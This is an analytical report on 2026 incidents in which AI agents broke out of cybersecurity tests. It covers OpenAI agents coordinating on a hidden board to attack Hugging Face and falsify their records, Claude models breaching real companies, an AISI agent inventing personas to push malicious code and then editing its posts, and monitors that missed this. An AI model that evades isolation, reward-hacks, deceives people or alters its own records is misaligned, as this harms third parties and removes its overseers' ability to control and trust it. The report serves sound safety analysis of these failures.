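In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have no known solution.

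OpenAI made several ordinary mistakes. It let the isolated agents install software through a shared internal service, which became their way out. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting online. The leaders who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not know how significant that discovery was, so they had the service rebuilt and let the tests resume. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but did not run them on these tests.

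Agents stuck on their exercises soon set up a new message board inside the rebuilt service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, using several previously unknown software flaws and login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. No person had told them to attack anyone outside the exercise.

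The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They took a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

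Investigators differ somewhat on what the agents were after. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online, which makes the attack reward hacking. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the hidden answer for any exercise. But they inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer by the intended route, so they searched for a way to fake that route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so attacking another company could not have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame".

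At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all small. In every case the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, never a person.

Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical and then joined it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly took part. One agent held back from harming a real company's systems until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it mapped what it could do.

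This case meets the definition of an exotic failure, because the agents evaded their isolation and falsified records in pursuit of an aim OpenAI did not intend. But the aim grew out of the test itself. The evidence also comes from a short investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week of activity. They agreed to let the company redact non-public information, but they report that every important redaction is mentioned.

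### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which its Claude models had also broken into real systems. All of them happened in exercises built by its partner Irregular, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open without either company knowing. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

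In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository that most Python programmers use. It took extensive steps to get an account there, including looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database.

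In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic found the fourth incident later. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the model recognized this and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model then broke into a third party's machine and kept collecting credentials until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Two human errors made this incident possible, including the misconfiguration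 that kept the model from abandoning the task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been told that they were offline and instructed to break into a target, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the simulation. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which the report gave as a reason for cautious optimism.

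On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now found two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

The main evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed what the model could see, and checked whether its actions changed. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of output from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely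 to recognize a real system. Apparently the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't trying to complete a task.

The same method produced different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, but it assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been chance, since the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

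None of this makes the four incidents clearly exotic. The models were misaligned, but the strict definition also requires deception, evasion or a bid for power, and Anthropic found no sign that they hid evidence of their actions, evaded oversight or had goals beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 comes closest to meeting that definition. When questioned afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers, and tests of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The incidents therefore show a mundane failure overlapping with misalignment, but whether it also overlapped with an exotic failure depends on how much weight this weak evidence deserves.

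### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how dangerous advanced models could be in the hands of a capable attacker. In late July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, including 10 in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

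Some of the human contribution was deliberate. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. There were also ordinary errors. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

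In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Other actions included sending harmful files to real people, planting hidden instructions for other AI tools, and leaving public offers of help for agents working on the same exercise. Later agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones.

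AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person's vigilance.

AISI concluded that the agent did all of this to finish its exercise. No one had told it to deceive, and the deception was a by-product. It is less clear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI describes its evidence so far as "a mixed picture". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier calls the pattern "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

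The faulty prompts can't be the full explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. The conditions can't be the full explanation either. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which implies that it misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. The runs were not independent, since agents left things for one another, but the gap suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the open connection.

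This is the clearest exotic failure of the four cases, because the agent lied to people and then altered the evidence. It happened over a connection that AISI had opened on purpose, in a test with several faulty prompts.

### Scripts for copying email

The evidence is thinnest for the case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. According to the Hindustan Times, an OpenAI agent lost the working text it had built up when its context was reset. It then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. It never ran them and sent no email, so there was no harm. The newspaper doesn't report the agent's task, or any human error beyond what OpenAI suggests about the cause.

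OpenAI thinks the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections" but is uncertain. Prompt injection is a mundane failure, and secretly copying email is the kind of harm such attacks aim to cause. If OpenAI is right, its attempt to fix a mundane failure produced something that resembles an exotic one.

The incident may have a less alarming explanation. Training a model to resist attacks probably involves showing it many of them, and an agent that had lost track of its task might reproduce one without pursuing any aim. The agent did not run the scripts, which is consistent with this explanation, but also with the agent abandoning a plan or never getting the chance to carry it out. The published evidence doesn't show whether this was an alignment failure, and the incident supports the overlap view only if OpenAI's tentative explanation is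 correct.

### What ordinary fixes would have changed

The table lists, for each case, a conventional measure that would probably have prevented the event, and what that measure would have left untouched.

| Case | Ordinary fix | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Stricter isolation, a response to the warnings in May, or monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Agents that cheat when stuck, falsify records and take on one another's aims |
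| Claude Mythos 5 | A closed internet connection | A model that explained away evidence that its target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A closed connection, or a clear statement of which targets were allowed | A model that treated being able to reach a target as permission to attack it |
| Anthropic's research model | A closed connection | A model that kept attacking in most re-runs |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A closed connection, or a working command for abandoning the task | A model that attacked a stranger's machine when it could not stop |
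| AISI's runs | Limits on internet use, or live monitoring that could block actions | A readiness to deceive people, even when the exercise had an honest solution |
| Email scripts | None needed, though a limit on recipients would probably have blocked them | Whatever led the agent to write them |

The middle column supports putting ordinary security first. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. OpenAI reports that in a later test, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although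 it made this estimate after learning what to look for.

Many of the new rules are also mundane. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that every exercise has a solution, state which targets are in scope, and verify the isolation before each test. It wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second is a claim that may be false. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

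However, the fixes are not equally ordinary. Anthropic's models used an open connection, and AISI had opened one deliberately. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but its agents got out by combining unknown flaws. Closing the connection was enough for Anthropic, but OpenAI has to build containment that can withstand agents skilled at finding new flaws.

Misalignment can also defeat some of the fixes meant to catch it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model was apparently not trying to fool anyone, but it had written so often that its environment was simulated that the monitors classified its actions as harmless.

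A simple formula helps in judging how much the overlap matters. If agents carry out *N* runs, a human lapse creates an opening in a fraction *h* of them, and an agent exploits an opening in a fraction *b* of the runs that have one, the expected number of incidents is

*I* = *N* × *h* × *b*

With invented figures of 10,000 runs, *h* = 2% and *b* = 5%, there would be 10 incidents. Each would have needed both a human lapse and a misbehaving agent, so one investigator could correctly attribute all 10 to operators and another could correctly attribute all 10 to misalignment. The shares would add up to 200%. Premise 4 of the breach-data argument, that a cause's share of incidents tracks its share of expected loss, assumes that each incident has only one cause, so it doesn't apply to these cases.

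Halving either *h* or *b* would halve the number of incidents, so the next dollar should go to whichever is cheaper to halve. In most of the 2026 cases that was probably *h*, since checking a connection costs little. But lapses are specific to a test environment, while a model's tendencies are present wherever people use it. Anthropic could make *h* almost zero for Irregular's exercises without affecting what Mythos 5 would do inside a customer's network. The formula also treats *h* as something people set, but the OpenAI agents created their own opening, so for capable agents *h* partly depends on the agent too.

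Of the three conditions for loss of control given earlier, the ordinary fixes remove an agent's opportunity but don't change its tendency. This is a problem for the stronger form of the overlap claim. Isolation and monitoring are useful against hackers, careless staff and misaligned agents, but changing a model's tendency takes different work. Anthropic found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning, and OpenAI is now teaching its models to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. Such training doesn't help the victim of a deepfake scam in which no AI system misbehaved. Even among the 148 database entries from May to July, at most a handful could carry both labels.

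### Ordinary mistakes in training

The misaligned tendencies may come from earlier, ordinary mistakes. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If a bug in a task lets the model score well by cheating, or the task has no honest solution, training rewards cheating.

To test how far this might go, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, then put it into simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. The model showed a propensity to break out of its test environment, attack simulated outside companies and tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree. Another model played the part of every system the agent touched, so the experiment supports the explanation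 but does not show what caused the real incidents.

In April, before any of this became public, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found that over 10% of the tasks had problems such as reward hacking, breakage and misconfiguration. Staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. Any software company would recognize this kind of quality-control failure, and it probably made the model more misaligned.

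OpenAI found a similar pattern in one training run for the model mainly responsible for the attack. Attempts to probe the test environment and to contact other agents both became more common, and the training later rewarded the probing.

The explanation has limits. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. The biased reasoning did not increase during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Anthropic also does not think cheating in training is the only source of misalignment. Still, the stronger overlap claim is at least partly right in the case of buggy tasks, because the same routine testing and repair reduces both kinds of failure.

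### The dispute over what to call them

Some observers still prefer an operational explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the September report as evidence of a problem in the evaluation supply chain, where companies remove a model's safeguards in places they control less well than anyone assumed. This explains why the incidents clustered in cybersecurity tests, but not why fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized real systems that the working copy had dismissed.

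The Indian Express reports that Narayanan and Kapoor now think companies have implemented basic controls less well than expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they don't think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were still working on tasks they had been given, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents have persistent goals of their own. They think the case for slowing AI development would be much stronger if increasingly capable systems began to defeat serious attempts to control them.

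Their first reason is only partly true of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues saw agents risk failing their own exercises by volunteering for experiments to produce information for the group, and OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks. These aims lasted only days and still served the shared purpose of beating the scorer, so they were far from a lasting agenda, but they had already drifted some way from what OpenAI had asked for.

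OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators went further in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describing it as a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. Carlsmith predicted that warning shots would become rarer as systems improved, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. At least one 2026 agent tried to hide from people. When challenged, the agent in AISI's most serious case edited its earlier posts and considered adopting a new identity. People caught it anyway, and one failed attempt doesn't show that warning shots are becoming rarer.

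Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, takes the strongest view. "OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure," he said in November, according to the Hindustan Times, and he thinks similar events could easily occur in financial markets. If loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, his description is fair for several days in July. OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents and didn't know there was anything to stop. Its security team began shutting down the test runs once it noticed, which suggests that the loss was temporary and due more to inattention than to resistance by the agents. The July events could not test Russell's larger question of how people could keep power over systems far more capable than themselves.

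Others object to the vocabulary. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words such as "scheming" and "rogue" can imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous when a harm is spectacular and as a mere tool when it is mundane, which she calls "responsibility laundering". She has identified a motive for companies to classify incidents one way or the other. A company that called its incident an operational failure would accept responsibility more plainly than one that blamed unexpected behaviour by its AI, but it would also play down a defect in its main product.

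Neither motive matters much if, as Scientific American writes of the AISI case, agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the behaviour to an older problem in machine learning, which would make the incidents a familiar failure with much greater reach. Anthropic likewise says its incidents represent no new kind of misalignment but have changed its view of how severe the consequences of known kinds can be.

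In the Georgetown analysis, Lemieux and Abouzeid do not choose between "operational" and "misaligned". They call the systems "deviant" rather than criminal, meaning that the systems broke some identifiable party's rules, whatever their reasons. They also treat who acted and why as separate questions. For the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, they have high confidence that AI agents carried out the actions but only medium confidence in any explanation. Anthropic, for example, revised its explanation between July and September without changing any claim about which model did what.

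They then ask who could have prevented each event, using three roles from criminology. A handler restrains the potential offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting. At OpenAI, the handler was missing because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and the place manager was too permissive because the shared software service could reach the internet. Hugging Face was the guardian, and its security system detected the attack but did not raise the alert's priority enough to summon staff. In the Anthropic cases, control of the setting failed twice, first when Irregular's isolation did not work and again when the public software repository accepted an account registered with a disposable address. AISI had deliberately weakened the handler, but the human guardians still protected the target.

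This is useful because it produces a list of things to fix without having to settle what the agents wanted. It also shows that people other than developers could have intervened. Lemieux and Abouzeid still give developers the primary responsibility in most of the types of incident they identify, and they stress that being able to prevent a harm doesn't make a victim responsible for it.

Their theory goes further, holding that deviance arises from failures in enforcing constraints "rather than from an inherent property of the agent". The evidence does not fully support this. Under the same weak constraints at AISI, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs and five other models not at all. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Containment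 determines whether a tendency to misbehave does damage, but models clearly differ in that tendency. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking and faulty test software explain much of the record at least as well as their criminological ideas do.

### Why the cases cannot give a frequency

The rates of such events that can be calculated from these cases differ by a factor of up to about 55 million. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic found seven runs with serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, or roughly 1 in 69 million. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time.

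The rates differ because their denominators count different things. Most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts presumably came from models with no internet access and no instruction to attack anything, so few offered any opportunity for the behaviour, whereas all of AISI's runs did. Anthropic also notes that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce the behaviour, because they reward persistence and finding ways round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times. A hazard rate measured in those tests would be a poor guide to the risk from an agent that books travel or answers customers. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

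The numerators are also unreliable. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they shared a message board and influenced one another, so it isn't clear whether they count as 700 failures or one. At AISI, one agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions. If the 122 runs had been independent, 10 bad ones would be consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 14%. But later agents reused what earlier ones had left, so the real uncertainty is larger.

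These cases are also known only because someone looked, found something and chose to publish it. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 such incidents. They point out that their collection contains no documented cases in which the controls held and nothing happened, and only AISI's report counts uneventful runs. They conclude that the collection cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's first search missed one of its own four incidents, which bears on whether incident records would show deceptive failures at all.

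The nuclear industry's precursor method could in principle turn these near misses into a rate of catastrophe, given the total exposure and the probability that each event would have become a catastrophe. For AISI's attempted attack on the open-source project, that probability would depend on how often volunteer maintainers accept malicious code from a persuasive stranger and how much damage the code could then do. Nobody has published an estimate of it. Exposure would depend on how many agents run with both the access and the freedom to do this kind of harm, which no one outside the companies knows.

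The list of incidents is still changing. OpenAI told ITPro that its wider review of agent activity was continuing and had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. It also said that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment across training, testing and use. Until one exists, each developer decides for itself which incidents to count.

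## Whether the mix of incidents changes as AI becomes more capable

Premise 3 of the breach-data argument is that the future mix of incidents will resemble the past mix. In computer security, each cause's share of incidents changed a good deal, but defenders already knew every cause. AI is a harder test for the premise because the systems themselves are changing, and some failures are impossible for weak systems.

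### Failures that need a competent system

A chatbot that only answers questions can invent a court case, but it can't delete a company's database unless it is given the means and permission to run commands. To cause harm that takes many steps, it would also have to get most of the steps right and work for some time without a person checking. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer during AISI's tests had to open accounts, keep several invented personas consistent and respond when someone challenged it.

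Harmful failures that require many correct steps could become common suddenly as AI improves. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan in about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% a step, it completes about 61%, so the harm becomes over 100 times as common even if the system attempts such plans no more often. Over the same improvement, the rate of a failure that takes only one mistake, such as an invented citation, falls from 10% to 1%. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so the 0.5% is too low, but a general gain in competence can still make simple failures rarer and elaborate ones more common.

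METR publishes the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete alone. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These estimates are imprecise. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent ones by up to 20%, METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, and it said its June figures were not robust. But the errors are small compared with the rise from minutes to more than a working day.

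At least one failure from 2026 could hardly have happened at the short end of that range. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, so as to "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. An agent needs such summaries only when a task involves more text than the agent can process at once, which rarely happens in a three-minute task.

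*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, raises the possibility that the leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. That would explain why models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests in the same year. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

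### Reasons the mix might stay the same

The same competence also makes systems more reliable, as the invented citation shows. Developers can also train later models to avoid unwanted behavior. Anthropic told the Associated Press that its newer models are less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions.

Capable AI also helps defenders, and attackers have so far used it mostly to do familiar things faster. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites Anthropic's claim that in 2025 its models became useful in practice for finding and fixing software flaws. It also cites Verizon's analysis of 793 people or groups whom Anthropic caught breaking its rules. The median one asked for help with about 15 distinct attack techniques, all already catalogued. If that pattern holds, AI will multiply incidents without adding new kinds.

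Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change mainly because institutions adopt technology slowly. Health care only partly fits this pattern. By May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Yet 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share of the year before. Among those users, 72% had turned to ChatGPT and only 15% to a product from a health-care provider. People used the technology without waiting for institutions to adopt it. Agents that run on an employee's own laptop could spread the same way.

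### What a rising count can mean

Both cases predict changes in how often incidents happen, and a database shows only how often people record them. Four factors connect the two:

recorded incidents = exposure × hazard rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

The number of recorded incidents depends on the amount of AI use, the number of incidents per unit of use, detection, and reporting. An incident is detected when somebody notices it and recognizes AI as a cause, and reported when the news reaches whoever keeps the record. In the table below, which uses invented figures, every row after the first has twice the first row's count.

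| Situation | Agent runs | Hazard rate | Detected | Reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Twice as much use | 2 million | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Twice as much reporting | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Riskier systems | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Safer systems, more use, closer scrutiny | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | 80% | 25% | 20 |

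In the last row the systems have become twice as safe. Only one row in the table involves a higher hazard rate.

For premise 3, more use matters as much as riskier systems, because either one means more actual harm. Suppose a record holds 90 frauds and 10 agent incidents. If people run five times as many agents and nothing else changes, the next record will hold 90 frauds and 50 agent incidents. The agents' share will rise from 10% to 36%, although no model has become riskier. Changes in detection and reporting, however, affect the record without changing the amount of harm.

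Those two chances are sensitive to small changes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* divides them into six filters. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If each filter lets through 70% of cases, 12% reach the database. At 80%, 26% do, so a modest improvement at every stage more than doubles the count.

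Several of the filters on incident reporting changed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI used to hold misalignment findings until it had several to publish in one report. Under the framework it announced in September, any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it. OpenAI says its reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, reports that on 10 October a new White House task force told companies to report rogue-agent cases at once or face consequences. If companies comply, incident counts for late 2026 will rise even if agents behave as they did in the spring.

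Incident totals also depend on how databases define an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. News coverage of incident counts can also add to those counts. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in the monitor for a news story about another project's monthly tally of incidents.

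### Separating exposure from hazard

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to pull the factors apart with a method from epidemiology, where researchers seldom know how many people a germ has reached. An analyst first fixes a narrow question, specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) for two successive periods. The change in harm per unit of exposure is

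ln(*H*₂/*H*₁) − ln(*E*₂/*E*₁)

which is negative whenever harm grows more slowly than exposure, however fast the raw count is rising. If plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, the analyst must abstain. The team applied the method to these questions, among others:

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crashes of driverless cars, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 reports | 57 million to 187 million miles | Fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles |
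| US chatbot conversations about self-harm that went badly, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million | 4 million to 12 million | Fell from about 60% to 33% |
| AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | Direction unclear | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams in the US, 2024 to 2025 | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The second row counts a conversation as bad if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The team found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of entries rose sixfold even though the team estimates that the rate of bad conversations nearly halved.

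The estimated improvement in chatbots is OpenAI's assessment of its own models, applied to every company's chatbot. The team calculated the number of bad conversations by multiplying its estimate of all such conversations by OpenAI's figures for how often its models answered poorly, so the number of conversations cancels out of the rate, apart from weighting the months. After allowing for uncertainty, the team put a 59% probability on the rate falling while use grows and 10% on both growing. The driverless-car result is firmer, at 91%, because US regulators require crash reports, although the team had to extrapolate part of the 2025 mileage.

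The method didn't work for misuse because attackers don't publish their failures. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nearly every recorded incident at the large firms was a breach, which suggests that they call in outside investigators only when data have been stolen. For deepfake scams, the closest figure is the FBI's count of investment-fraud complaints, which rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of the victims of mass-market fraud complain to a consumer body or a government agency, and nobody counts the people who ignore a scam message.

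These results support the view that greater capability makes AI more reliable, at least for the two accident-like harms. They can't show whether new kinds of failure are appearing, because the method compares a defined harm across two periods, and a harm that nobody has defined yet has no earlier period to compare against. The team writes that applying the method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

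### The Loss of Control Observatory

The largest attempt to count agents that deceive or disobey their users is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from AISI. The team collected about 3.4 million posts made on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of these from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence. The team kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, merged those about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

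A post scored 5 if it clearly showed behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and an ordinary error was the less plausible explanation. Scheming requires both misalignment and concealment, so the team calls the incidents "scheming-related". Two experts independently scored 52 posts, with a kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. The labels are therefore more consistent than the severity ratings in MIT's tracker.

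The monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and posts complaining about AI in general grew 1.3-fold. If the 1.7-fold growth measures people's readiness to report, dividing it out leaves a 2.9-fold rise, so use of agents would have had to nearly triple in four months for the hazard rate to stay flat. That is plausible, since developers released several agentic models in those months, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents. But the growth in posts is a poor control. Some people post about lying agents because their agents have lied, so dividing by 1.7 also removes some of the real increase in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, more capable models, changed tendencies or changed reporting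 could each explain the rise.

The later counts make a steady climb look less likely. The centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, and IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. If the winter's growth had continued, July would have had about 2,000. If the Observatory's method has not changed, the count halved between March and June and then returned to roughly its March level. Model capability did not halve over the same months, so something other than capability must account for a good part of the count.

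The reported near-doubling in July also starts from a low month, with 5.3 incidents a day in June and 9.9 in July. If the 1,664 incidents in the headline cover January to 9 August, the average was about 7.5 a day. News of the attack on Hugging Face could have made users quicker to post their own cases, but only late in July, because the attack happened in the middle of the month. Nobody has measured whether it did.

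The Observatory uses "loss of control" broadly. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that reportedly removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel uses the phrase more strictly, for systems that people cannot reliably control. The gym member could presumably have switched the agent off. Most of the Observatory's incidents would probably not count as loss of control under the panel's definition.

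Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found was minor or easy to reverse, largely because agents still work mainly with software, which people can restore from backups. The exceptions include a coding agent that destroyed a system holding two and a half years of student submissions. Another agent, told to clear a cache, erased an entire drive containing years of photographs. An internal Amazon agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

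The most damaging cases had weaker evidence of scheming than some less damaging ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the deletions and the outage could have come from misunderstood instructions. Their highest-scoring incident, the only 8, did far less material damage. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest score that qualified, so a slightly stricter scorer would have counted far fewer.

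Rising capability could also change how incidents are scored. Under the scoring instructions, doubtful cases count as ordinary errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect misunderstanding to become a less convincing excuse as models get better at following instructions. Deleting the same folder might therefore score 4 for a weak model and 5 for a strong one, so the number of higher-scoring incidents could rise without any change in behaviour.

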